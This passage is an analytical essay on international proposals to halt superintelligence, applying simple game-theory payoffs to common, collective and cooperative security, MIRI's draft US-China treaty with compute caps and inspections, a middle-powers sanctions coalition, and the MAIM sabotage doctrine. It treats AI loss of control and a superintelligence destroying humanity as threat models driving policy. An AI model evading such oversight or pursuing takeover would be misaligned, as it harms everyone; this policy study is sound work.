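As before, a state does better by restraining itself if it thinks the chance q that the other will do the same is greater than 2/3. A state that puts the chance at one-half will build, although it would prefer that neither did.

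Supporters of common security would say that such a state overestimates what it would gain by building alone. Katzke and Futerman give three reasons for this view. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may attack the data centres before the system is finished, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war small. A state in a hurry is more likely to lose control of what it builds. And even if it keeps control, the few people in charge of the system could seize power at home. Secrecy would not solve the problem, because a rival that can spy on the project keeps pace, and one that cannot has more reason to attack.

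If these dangers reduce the value of building alone from 3 to 1, restraint is the better choice when 4q > q + 2(1 − q), or q > 0.4. The state that put the chance at one-half will now hold back, even without a new treaty or better information about its rival.

Katzke and Futerman's own example is more favourable still. Mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual building 1, while a state that builds alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. Restraint then pays whenever q exceeds one-ninth. (Read in the usual order, their printed table gives the 2 to the state that restrains alone, but their argument works only the other way round.)

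All this depends on leaders accepting the correction. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it thought the chance of Chinese restraint was above 90%. If its scientists persuaded it that the risk of losing control was really 30%, that threshold would fall to 70%, and it would hold back because it already puts the chance of Chinese restraint at 80%.

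Collective security keeps the payoff of 3 for building alone but subtracts a penalty from it. Suppose other states threaten a lone builder with a loss of 2 points and carry out the threat half the time. The expected penalty is 1, so building alone is worth 2, and restraint is the better choice when q is greater than 0.5. This assumes no penalty if both states build, since the remaining countries would probably be too weak to punish two great powers at once.

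If the other states always enforced the penalty, the threshold would fall to 0.4, the same as under common security, so the threshold cannot be used to tell which idea a proposal relies on. The proposal relies on common security if the state holds back because building would endanger it even without a penalty, and on collective security if it holds back because other states have promised to penalize it.

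Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs when survival is at stake. They were discussing commitments such as public pledges, but the same doubt applies to penalties. If every payoff is a hundred times larger and the expected penalty is still 1, the threshold falls only from 0.667 to 0.664. Trade sanctions will not restrain a government that expects its survival to depend on superintelligence, unless the sanctions threaten something of comparable value.

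Cooperative security is meant to raise q without changing the payoffs or the threshold. At q = 0.5, the state expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from building. If declarations and inspections raise q to 0.8, it expects 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from building, so it holds back.

Deterrence subtracts a penalty, as collective security does, but the threat comes from a single rival. Collective defence can raise the payoff of 0 for a member that held back, because its allies may protect it. If they raise the payoff to 1, restraint pays above one-half. A defensive coalition that forms after one state has built superintelligence cannot affect that state's decision to build it, unless the state foresaw the coalition.

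The ideas differ more in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where building alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint 3. Taking 2 points off the value of building alone, as common security did before, still makes restraint worthwhile when q is above 2/3. A 2-point penalty works only if the chance of enforcement is above one-half. Inspection alone makes no difference in this game, so a proposal that relies only on inspection assumes that its members already prefer mutual restraint to building alone.

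### Mixed texts

Most detailed proposals contain clauses of more than one kind. The reader should classify each clause separately, then ask which clauses the others depend on. One test is to remove a clause and see whether the parties would still have a reason to keep the rest.

*The Manhattan Trap*, for example, uses common security's argument that a race would endanger even its winner. It also proposes verification by satellites, auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips, which are tools of cooperative security. It relies largely on deterrence rather than formal enforcement, since a state that cheated would risk war.

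The agreement Katzke and Futerman propose would lose little without the prospect of war, since they think it would rarely need enforcing. But if winning the race were safe, each state might most want to build alone, and inspectors could only report the cheating. The proposal therefore rests on common security, and its other parts support it.

Inspection probably matters more than Katzke and Futerman allow. They suggest that two states could trust each other once each had shown that it was rational. But in their game, it is also rational for a state to build if it expects the other to build. Two rational governments that doubted each other could therefore both race, and each would need some evidence about the other to avoid this.

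Some proposals have no single clause on which all the others depend. If the parts deal with different dangers, the reader should classify them separately, as with the Palme Commission's proposals for the superpowers and for border wars. If two parts deal with the same danger and the proposal would fail if either were removed, it relies on the ideas behind both, and the reader has to check whether those ideas are compatible.

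### Thin texts

Public declarations are often too short to classify. A reader can still write down the answers a declaration gives, leave the others blank, and see which ideas those answers rule out. Warm adjectives don't count as answers. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens with a "shared interest and common responsibility" in building safe AI, which is compatible with every column of the table.

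The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* appeared in 2025 and has more than 71,000 signatures. The signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and until it has "strong public buy-in". The statement thus specifies what to give up and the conditions for lifting the ban. An introductory paragraph lists dangers ranging from unemployment to human extinction and mentions the companies that want to build the technology.

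The statement does not specify who would impose the ban, who would check compliance or what would happen to a violator. One signatory could want a treaty between Washington and Beijing, another a worldwide ban with sanctions, and a third only domestic laws. A government that planned to enforce the ban by threatening other countries' data centres could also sign. The statement is compatible with all three ideas, so it would be a mistake to cite it as support for any one of them.

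The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable" red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms". It did not specify what the lines would prohibit or whom they would be enforced against. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, a policy organisation, manage the campaign.

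The campaign's FAQ gives examples of red lines, but the organisers do not endorse any particular one, and the choice could change how the proposal is classified. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would mainly reassure rival nuclear powers, as common security requires. A ban on systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction would target users nobody has yet identified, and many more countries would have to carry it out.

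In the same answers, the organisers suggest that national governments would license and audit AI developers and punish violations, while an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check compliance. This is closest to cooperative security, because the penalties would fall on companies and the organisers propose none for a government that breaks the agreement. They also warn that their answers may not reflect the views of every signatory, so the answers are only weak evidence of what the signatories support.

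The proposal cites the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 to show that smaller powers can make binding rules even when the largest military powers refuse to join. Its "coalition of the willing" could begin negotiations in the same way. This would not be a defensive coalition, because it would negotiate rather than fight. The treaty is a poor precedent, though, because a country that gives up landmines makes its own fields safer whatever other countries do, while a country that gives up superintelligence can still be endangered by a system that a holdout builds.

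The organisers were more specific in 2026. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (24 September 2026) calls for limits on recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves itself. The three groups want auditors who choose their own tests and can publish the results, prompt reports of serious incidents, and an independent authority with power over developers. They also urge governments to start negotiating international thresholds and a body able to verify them. These demands strengthen the case for classifying the campaign as cooperative security, though the groups still do not say what would happen to a government that cheated.

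The Future of Life Institute signed that statement, but its president made a different proposal on the same day. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) called on every country to license AI companies, make them and their executives liable for harm, halt the most dangerous developments and exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. This is national regulation and fits none of the columns. Excluding a company from a market resembles a sanction, but each government would do it at home, with no promise to act together. The proposal would become something like collective security if governments agreed to close their markets jointly to companies from any country that broke a common ban.

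*Say No To Reckless AI*, a declaration that the campaign group Ekō is collecting signatures for, repeats the demand for a ban on superintelligence and adds demands for off-switches and independent oversight. These would also bind developers, but they do not specify what obligations states would have to one another.

Governments have moved more slowly than the campaigners wanted. On 21 September 2026, a group of countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. On 23 November, just over five weeks before the red-lines deadline, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports.

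The United States has objected to global control of AI. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, so a cooperative scheme could not work without it, and a collective one would have great difficulty restraining it. Its objection to global control still leaves room for a bargain between the United States and China alone.

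## A proposed agreement led by the United States and China to halt superintelligence

The most detailed plan for an agreement led by the United States and China comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues there published a draft of fifteen articles, with notes on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Other countries would join the agreement, which would stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely. That could take decades. Scher and his colleagues conceded that neither government was yet worried enough to sign.

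MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), an essay from the same month, compares the plan to a wartime partnership of rivals against a common enemy. MIRI's later *Summary* compares it to the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. Neither comparison identifies the idea that connects the articles.

### The danger and the members

The danger in the preamble is superintelligence itself, which the parties expect to kill everyone on Earth. Article II defines superintelligence as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI has that ability, so the article presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, whatever the project's actual purpose.

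Scher and his colleagues describe a second danger in the notes. They expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and they warn that this suspicion could bring down the whole agreement. Common security addresses this kind of mutual fear.

The agreement needs both the United States and China. By the paper's estimate, if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The bargain between the two therefore comes first, but a halt lasting decades would also require enforcing the ban in other countries.

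Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but cannot easily sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and his colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors under a separate arrangement, as it already does for nuclear materials.

### What each party gives up

Article IV bans training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. The limit for further training of existing models is 10^23 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report it in advance, show inspectors the code and data, and use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the site and approve the run in writing. Developers need no permission for runs below 10^22 FLOP.

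Article V gives each party 120 days to move every set of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s into declared sites that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. The threshold is based on how long a hidden cluster would need to break the training limit of 10^24 FLOP. At a realistic speed, sixteen H100s would take about two years, a hundred would take about four months, and 100,000 would take less than three hours.

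Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site and check how they are used there. Training requires much faster links between chips than running a finished model does, so one way to guard against training is to connect the chips with slow cables. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

Limits on computing power would not work for long if research continued freely. Scher and his colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP to train would take 10^22, and anyone with sixteen H100s could train it in about a week without telling anybody. Article VIII therefore restricts research into much more efficient general-purpose training, better AI chips, and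 ways to spread training across many sites.

The research limits are probably the hardest part to verify. Article IX provides for interviews with researchers and for auditors inside high-risk organisations. The leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, by the paper's estimate, so governments might be able to keep track of many of them. But a few people with ordinary computers could work on a different approach to AI, and a foreign intelligence service might never notice.

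The same limits would require different sacrifices from the two countries. The paper acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead in AI. China would have to accept a smaller stock of chips, perhaps permanently, because Article VI allows the parties' governing council to cap annual production. Based on Epoch AI's estimates of each country's computing power, the United States could train AI about seven times as fast as China if both abandoned the agreement on the same day. The Palme Commission wanted rough parity between rivals for this kind of reason, but no article in MIRI's draft provides for it.

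### Two designs for the council

An earlier version of the plan, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. The two drafts have the same training limits and nearly identical articles on force and withdrawal, and differ mainly in who is in charge.

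| | Book's draft | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Executive Council** | Fifteen members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, which may admit others |
| **Council decisions** | By majority in most cases | By consensus |
| **Other parties** | One vote each in a conference that sets policy and the budget | A possible seat in discussions, but no vote |
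| **Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP** | May go ahead if the international agency does not respond within 30 days, though it can take longer | Needs approval from an American and a Chinese inspector |
| **Checking compliance** | An international agency | The two leading countries, with help from a technical body |
| **Amendments** | Fail if any party objects | Need only the council's consent |

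In the book's draft, eight of the fifteen council members could order an inspection in the United States over its objection, whereas the MIRI agreement lets either the United States or China block an inspection.

The later MIRI agreement gives other countries much less say than the book's draft. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need permission from American and Chinese officials, and France could not vote on the rules they applied. Information would also go mainly to the American and Chinese governments. The technical body would pass them everything it has, and they would also use their own intelligence services to check compliance. In the book's draft, the agency keeps what it learns about a training run to itself unless it finds a violation.

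So the inspections are only partly an example of cooperative security. They use the tools that Carter and colleagues wanted. But under the Carter scheme, every significant power could see that the others were complying, whereas most parties to the MIRI agreement would have to rely on what the United States and China told them. Scher and his colleagues chose this arrangement because they thought neither leading country would accept anyone else's word about the other. They are probably right, and their reasoning suggests that they designed the inspections mainly for two rivals. MIRI's later summary describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" just the United States and China.

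### Reasons to comply

The main reason Scher and his colleagues give for complying is that superintelligence would endanger the country that built it as much as any other. They call a race "lose-lose" and describe the apparent incentive to cheat as illusory. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction should persuade governments to stop.

In a variant of the earlier games, two states each get 4 if both hold back from building superintelligence. If superintelligence turns out to be safe, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a state that builds it alone gets 6 while the other gets 0, and each gets 2 if both build it.

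Now suppose there is a 10% chance that superintelligence kills everyone, whether one state builds it or both do, and that each state values this outcome at −50. Building alone is worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 50 = 0.4, less than the 4 from mutual restraint. If the other state builds, holding back is worth −5 and building is worth −3.2. The game is now a Stag Hunt, and a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-third chance that the other will hold back too.

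A 10% risk is therefore enough to restrain a government only if it regards extinction as much worse than losing the race. If it valued extinction at −10, building alone would still be worth 4.4, and it would build. Even at −50, it would need some confidence that its rival would also hold back, which inspections could provide. A government that was certain superintelligence would kill everyone would gain nothing by building it, and would want inspections only to find out whether it had to stop someone else from doing so.

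Countries would also have an economic reason to comply. Only parties may own large numbers of AI chips, so a country that stayed out or left would lose AI services it already values.

### After a breach

The first steps in a dispute resemble those of cooperative security. If one party suspects another of a breach, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The council can then order an inspection, and the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. A large data centre could exceed the agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP long before this procedure ended. But the limit is deliberately low, and a run a thousand times as large would take 100,000 H100s almost four months, so inspectors might still have time to interrupt a more dangerous project.

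If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". Under Article XII, these include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A party may take them against any state or group, inside or outside the agreement, that is trying to build superintelligence. The party needs "credible evidence", should normally try sanctions and diplomacy first, and must stop when the threat ends. It does not need the council's permission, but the council reviews the action afterwards.

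Under Article XII a party "may" act, whereas collective security would require it to. Article I requires parties to assist reasonable measures against outsiders "or not impede" them, so a government could meet this duty by doing nothing. Parties also promise not to retaliate for a justified strike. This is closer to deterrence by individual states, with the other members' consent given in advance, than to a joint response.

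The trade restrictions come closer to collective security. All parties promise to ban sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to outsiders unless the technical body makes an exception. They accept this duty in advance, and the ban covers any country that stays out, whether friend or rival. It resembles the League of Nations' trade sanctions more than anything in a military alliance.

The legal basis for force is weak. Article XII cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that right concerns armed attacks, and training a model is not one. Parties can agree not to treat strikes on one another as aggression, but a country outside the agreement has made no such promise and could regard the bombing of its data centre as the start of a war.

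The historical precedents offer limited support. Scher and his colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberweapon that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. The precedents show that powerful states sometimes use force to stop a weaker one's weapons programme, but not what would happen if the United States or China attacked a data centre in the other country.

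A country leaving the agreement would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Afterwards it would still be subject to Protective Actions. In cooperative security, members stay because they continue to consent, but the withdrawal article is meant to keep the halt binding on a country that no longer consents. This might work against a small country, but the United States would have to hand over or destroy most of the world's AI chips, and other countries could hardly force it to do so. The notes mention a stronger option, not included in the draft, in which each of the two leading countries could permanently shut down the other's chips remotely.

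### The comparison with a wartime coalition

MIRI's essay is mainly a reply to people who doubt that the United States and China would ever work together on a halt. It gives examples of rivals who joined forces against a common enemy, including Athens and Sparta, which resisted Persia together, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended a civil war to fight Japan. MIRI argues that governments would set aside old grievances and accept large costs if they considered superintelligence at least as dangerous as Nazi Germany. The Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of its annual output at its peak, far more than MIRI expects a halt to cost.

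The essay also says that coalitions are "not about deterring threats, but about defeating them". MIRI imagines a future in which one of the two leading governments is fairly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other has serious doubts about building it. In this scenario, some other states and companies are still convinced that whoever wins the race to build it will gain unlimited wealth and power. No threat would deter them, so the coalition has to make it impossible for them to build superintelligence.

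In the notes to Article XII, however, Scher and his colleagues call "this deterrence regime" central to the agreement's effectiveness. They want military force to be available so that the regime will hold even against governments that mistakenly think superintelligence would benefit them, the same actors that the essay considers impossible to deter.

The conflict is smaller if "deterrence" includes convincing an opponent that its attempt will fail, which specialists call *deterrence by denial*. The notes to Article V use this term. Suppose a government values superintelligence at 1,000 and gives itself a 50% chance of building it. To stop the government by threatening punishment, the coalition would have to threaten an expected loss of more than 500. If the attempt itself would cost 10, the coalition could instead stop the government by reducing its chance of success below 1%. MIRI is right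 that punishment may be useless against someone who expects an enormous gain, but for the same reason, denial has to be almost perfect.

The larger difficulty is that superintelligence is unlike the enemy a defensive coalition faces. Such a coalition forms against a threat that already exists, but according to MIRI, a superintelligence would probably be too powerful to defeat once it existed. The essay also acknowledges that the threat is not external in the way that a hostile state is. It suggests imagining a "country of geniuses in a data center" as a foreign enemy, but that data centre could belong to one of the partners. The essay's last sentence itself warns that either the United States or China might create the superintelligence.

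Each partner's main contribution to a halt is to refrain from prohibited work, which the other cannot verify without inspections. In 1943, by contrast, the United States could tell that the Soviet Union was fighting Germany by looking at the front, and did not need inspectors in Soviet factories. A wartime ally that stopped fighting would weaken the coalition, but under MIRI's assumptions a partner that secretly built superintelligence would itself become the threat.

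Wartime coalitions are also short-lived. The longest of MIRI's seven examples, between the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, lasted ten years by the essay's dates, and the two sides then resumed their civil war. A halt might have to last several times as long, without battles or visible progress to remind the public why it was needed. MIRI points out that the Allies planned the postwar financial system while they were still fighting, and wants similar planning for the end of a halt. But the parties to a halt would also have to decide which of them could build superintelligence afterward, and the Allies faced no comparable question.

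The comparison works best when the danger comes from a third country. If the United States and China had both stopped developing superintelligence and then discovered a project elsewhere, they would face a danger outside their own borders that they could defeat together, and their rivalry might matter little while they did so. One reader who replied to MIRI's essay thought such a coalition could form even if both governments believed they could control superintelligence, because neither would want an opponent to have it. That is plausible, but this motive gives neither government a reason to stop its own work.

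### Countries that stay outside

In a separate post, MIRI answers the objection that a halt would fail because some countries would never join. Making advanced AI chips depends on a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. MIRI argues that if those countries and China joined, outsiders could not make the chips, and the ones they already had would wear out or become obsolete.

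The agreement would make it hard to get around the shortage. Outsiders could not secretly rent chips for training, because inspectors would monitor the members' data centres. People and companies from member states could not fund, teach or equip banned research abroad. Members would offer computing power for approved uses to countries that joined, and could ban imports of AI services from countries that did not. If a project continued anyway, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage it, and finally destroy its hardware.

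This is a good argument that the agreement does not need every country, but not that it could work without the main suppliers or without China, which is developing its own chip industry. "Partial membership" here means the two rivals, their close allies and most other countries with many advanced chips.

MIRI admits that a halt without global coverage cannot eliminate the danger, because a single uncontrolled superintelligence anywhere would be enough for catastrophe. Under a partial halt, the most careful developers slow down while the most reckless continue. Researchers might move to countries outside the agreement, and a member could hide its own banned work in one of them. A government that learned of an outside project, and doubted that the other members could stop it, might break the agreement and join the race.

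MIRI's main historical examples support the objection better than the reply. It cites North Korea and Iran to show how the world can treat countries that pursue forbidden technology. North Korea still has nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. Repeated sabotage and bombing have set back Iran's program, but this has involved armed conflict. The notes to MIRI's draft also list India, Pakistan and Israel as countries that acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many people consider that treaty a success because the number of nuclear states has stayed small, but a ban on superintelligence would fail if even one country built it.

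A long halt makes this harder. Even if the members kept an outsider's chance of success to 1% a year, the chance over thirty years would be about 26%. MIRI could reply that the present race is worse, since it expects that race to end in disaster much sooner. An imperfect halt is worth having for a government that shares this expectation, but a government that thinks disaster unlikely would have to weigh the same 26% against decades of lost benefits and the possibility of war with a country that refuses to join.

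Delay would also weaken the agreement. Scher and his colleagues focused on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to do much of the research towards superintelligence. They warned that if later models could, inspectors would have to control how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones, and that this might be impossible.

### The clause the other articles depend on

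Removing one part of the agreement at a time shows which part the others depend on. Without Article XII, governments convinced of the danger would still have reason to stop and to inspect each other. They could also still attack a holdout because, as Scher and his colleagues concede, no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it considers necessary for its own security. Article XII only makes that threat clearer and is meant to limit its abuse.

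Removing the inspections would do more damage. Each of the two leading governments would have to guess what the other was doing, and in the game above, a government would resume building if it put the chance of its rival's restraint below one-third. Without the promise, though, the inspections would have nothing to check.

That promise is the ban in Articles I and IV as it applies to the United States and China. If the ban did not bind them, the remaining articles would in effect reserve superintelligence for those two countries. Others would have little reason to give up their projects or admit inspectors, and the race that MIRI fears most would continue.

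The agreement therefore rests mainly on common security, because the two rivals stop for the sake of their own survival and neither can secure it alone. The concept does not fit exactly, because the Palme Commission feared that a frightened government would attack, while MIRI fears that a government will build something it cannot control, whether out of fear, ambition or error. Reassurance can ease the fear, but it does not restrain a government that feels safe from its rival and wrongly believes that its engineers have solved the problem of control.

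MIRI's claim that deterrence is central is most convincing for weaker states outside the agreement. Between two nuclear powers, a threat to bomb data centres is hard to believe because it is dangerous to carry out. If Washington or Beijing became confident that it could control superintelligence and resumed work, inspectors might reveal this, but the other government would then have to choose between joining the race and risking a war.

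## Proposals to put pressure on states that keep building

Most countries could neither win an AI race between the United States and China nor stop it alone, though they would share the consequences. Several proposals aim to change this by penalizing any state that keeps building. They differ in which states would impose the penalties and whether those states would also stop building.

### An agreement among middle powers

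In late 2025 a group of researchers drafted an agreement for *middle powers*, countries such as France, India or Brazil that have some influence in the world but cannot compete in the race to build superintelligence. Without such an agreement, the researchers argue, a middle power may have to ally itself with a superpower and hope that the superpower still respects its sovereignty after winning the race. Even a superpower that intended to do so could not if it lost control of its AI. The researchers therefore want middle powers to work together to prevent anyone, including superpowers, from building superintelligence.

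Members would accept limits and inspections themselves. The draft leaves those rules to a separate framework, such as the verification articles of MIRI's agreement. It focuses on how to make other countries accept the rules when neither superpower has signed.

Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and imports of AI services from them. The draft would also set red lines for AI research, each with its own penalty. As an outsider moved on to more dangerous work, members would go from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally complete economic isolation. All members would impose each penalty at the same time, so that the outsider could predict the penalty and would have no single country to retaliate against. Members would also recognise the most dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, so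 that in extreme cases a member could claim a right of self-defence.

This is closer to collective security than MIRI's agreement is. Members must respond together even to a breach that has not harmed them, and the red lines apply to whoever crosses them. Red lines with fixed penalties also leave governments less to decide than they had under the League of Nations, although somebody would still have to establish that a secret project had crossed a red line.

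The agreement does not fully fit the model of collective security. Members would be required to impose sanctions but only allowed to use force. The most likely offenders, the United States and China, are also known in advance and outside the agreement, so both would see it as an alliance against them until they joined.

The right of self-defence would probably add little. Like the clause on force in MIRI's agreement, it would not bind countries that had not signed. Few middle powers could attack an American or Chinese data centre, and both superpowers have nuclear weapons to deter those that could.

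### What a fifth of the world economy could do

The agreement would take effect once its signatories together had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, no member would have to bear the economic cost of sanctions or provoke a superpower. The researchers thought this threshold was high enough to put real pressure on a superpower, and that middle powers alone could reach it.

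At market exchange rates, the United States produces about 26% of world GDP and China about 17%. The signatories would therefore need to account for slightly more than a third of the rest. The population threshold is harder to meet. The European Union and Britain together exceed 20% of GDP but have only about 6% of the world's people, and adding Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia would raise that to about 9%. Rich countries could not activate the agreement without some populous poorer ones. The European Union and India together would narrowly meet both thresholds, with about 21% of GDP and 23% of population.

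A coalition that only just met the thresholds would have a smaller economy than the United States and a slightly larger one than China, but it would be far weaker in AI. Epoch AI estimates that all the countries outside the two superpowers have together received only 18% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022. A coalition with a third of that would have one-twelfth as much as the United States, so it could hardly threaten to win the race itself.

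The coalition's best leverage would be over chip manufacturing, which neither threshold measures. A coalition that included the Netherlands could stop sales of ASML's lithography machines, and one that included South Korea could withhold memory chips. An equally large coalition without either country would have much less to withhold. The United States could retaliate by withholding the light source, made in California, that ASML's most advanced machines depend on.

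The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which discourages a state from starting something, from *compellence*, which makes it stop or change what it is already doing. He thought compellence was usually harder, because the target has to give way in public. Both superpowers already have large AI industries, so the coalition would mostly be attempting compellence.

Whether sanctions could work also depends on how close superintelligence seems. Suppose a government values superintelligence at ten years of national output, and an embargo would cost 5% of output a year for four years, or a fifth of one year's output in total. The embargo would cost more than the expected gain from building only if the government put its chance of success below 2%. At 10%, the expected gain would be five times the cost of the embargo.

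The researchers accept this. They expect diplomacy and trade measures to be enough if countries adopt the agreement early, but fear that even complete isolation may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach. That moment is probably closer now than when they wrote. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its successors. One of the researchers has argued that sanctions could still slow a superpower down and give middle powers time to prepare a more serious military deterrent. Most middle powers would need many years to do so.

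The researchers also hope the coalition's growth will eventually lead the superpowers to give up racing. If China joined a coalition that had just met the thresholds, the members would have about 37% of world GDP against America's 26%. If the United States joined instead, they would have about 46% against China's 17%. Each superpower could badly weaken the other by signing first. But the first to sign would also have to stop building while its rival continued, which is the worst outcome for a player in both the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. It would take that risk only if it expected the enlarged coalition to stop the rival in time.

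### Pressure on individual members

A reader of the proposal objected that the United States would not have to confront the whole coalition. It could press members one at a time and make leaving early attractive to each, and China has its own ways of doing this.

The United States has shown that it can single countries out. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped exports of AI computing power to most of the world. CNAS (2025), a Washington security think tank, observed that the caps, though since rescinded, signalled that the government was able and willing to control other countries' access. Washington could offer a wavering member as many chips as that country wanted, or threaten to cut off its supply. Many middle powers also depend on American troops or weapons for their defence.

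Losing one member could greatly weaken the sanctions. If India left a coalition with the European Union, the remaining members would fall below both thresholds. The agreement would not necessarily lapse, because treaties normally stay in force when membership drops below the number that activated them, but the same sanctions would have less effect.

One of the researchers conceded that the proposal's first version had not dealt with this problem, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. Such penalties might work, since the coalition could hurt a small former member much more than it could hurt the United States, but they would also make governments more hesitant to join.

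The researcher also answered that the coalition needs deep conviction. Leaders would be hard to bribe if they believed that, even if nobody lost control of superintelligence, the best they could expect was for a dominant United States to absorb or dismantle their country. This is plausible, and such conviction also reduces free riding, because a government with so much to lose has more reason to contribute. But the conviction has to last through elections in many countries. It also has to be present from the start, whereas the thresholds count a half-hearted signatory's GDP and population in full.

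### Threats to disable a rival's project

The best-known proposal for restraint by threat does not rely on a coalition. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state developing superintelligence endangers all the others. If it loses control of the system, everyone is at risk, and if it keeps control, it may be able to overpower its rivals and even make their nuclear weapons useless. Rivals that want to survive therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it is finished, and a state that expects this has less reason to begin.

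They call this arrangement *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They believe the leading AI powers are already in this position, because a large AI project is much easier to disrupt than to protect. The responses they have in mind range from covert interference to an open attack on the project's buildings.

This is *deterrence by denial* with some punishment added. The Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as before (4 for building alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual building and 0 for holding back alone), shows what it could achieve. Suppose a state that holds back can disable a lone builder's project 80% of the time. When the sabotage succeeds, neither state has superintelligence. That outcome is worth 3 to the saboteur but only 2 to the builder, who has wasted the investment.

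Building alone is now worth 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Holding back while the rival builds is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, more than the 2 from joining the race. Each state therefore does better by holding back, whatever the other does. Inspection alone could not produce this result in this game.

The result depends on sabotage doing little harm to the saboteur. If the builder retaliates and the saboteur loses 1 point, holding back against a builder is worth only 1.4 points, and the state would rather race. The game becomes a Stag Hunt, in which a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

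The nuclear comparison also fails on timing. Under mutual assured destruction, a government retaliates after an unmistakable attack. Under MAIM, it has to act while the rival's project is unfinished and may look like ordinary commercial work. It risks attacking a nuclear power over a commercial product if it acts too soon, and losing to the rival if it waits too long. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, counting setting thresholds, signalling intentions and watching rival projects among the problems that have no clean technical solution.

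Their historical examples only weakly support the claim that rivals will act. They recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries built nuclear weapons. The threat of sabotage has so far not stopped companies from using AI to build better AI. Perhaps no government yet regards that work as a bid for dominance, but if so, it is unclear what would count as one.

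MAIM is not collective security, even though all states would be in danger, because no government promises anything to another. The United States and China would each disable the other's project to protect itself. A country such as Brazil, which could probably disable neither project, would have no claim on anyone's help. If Washington and Beijing chose to tolerate each other's projects, they would not be breaking a promise to other countries.

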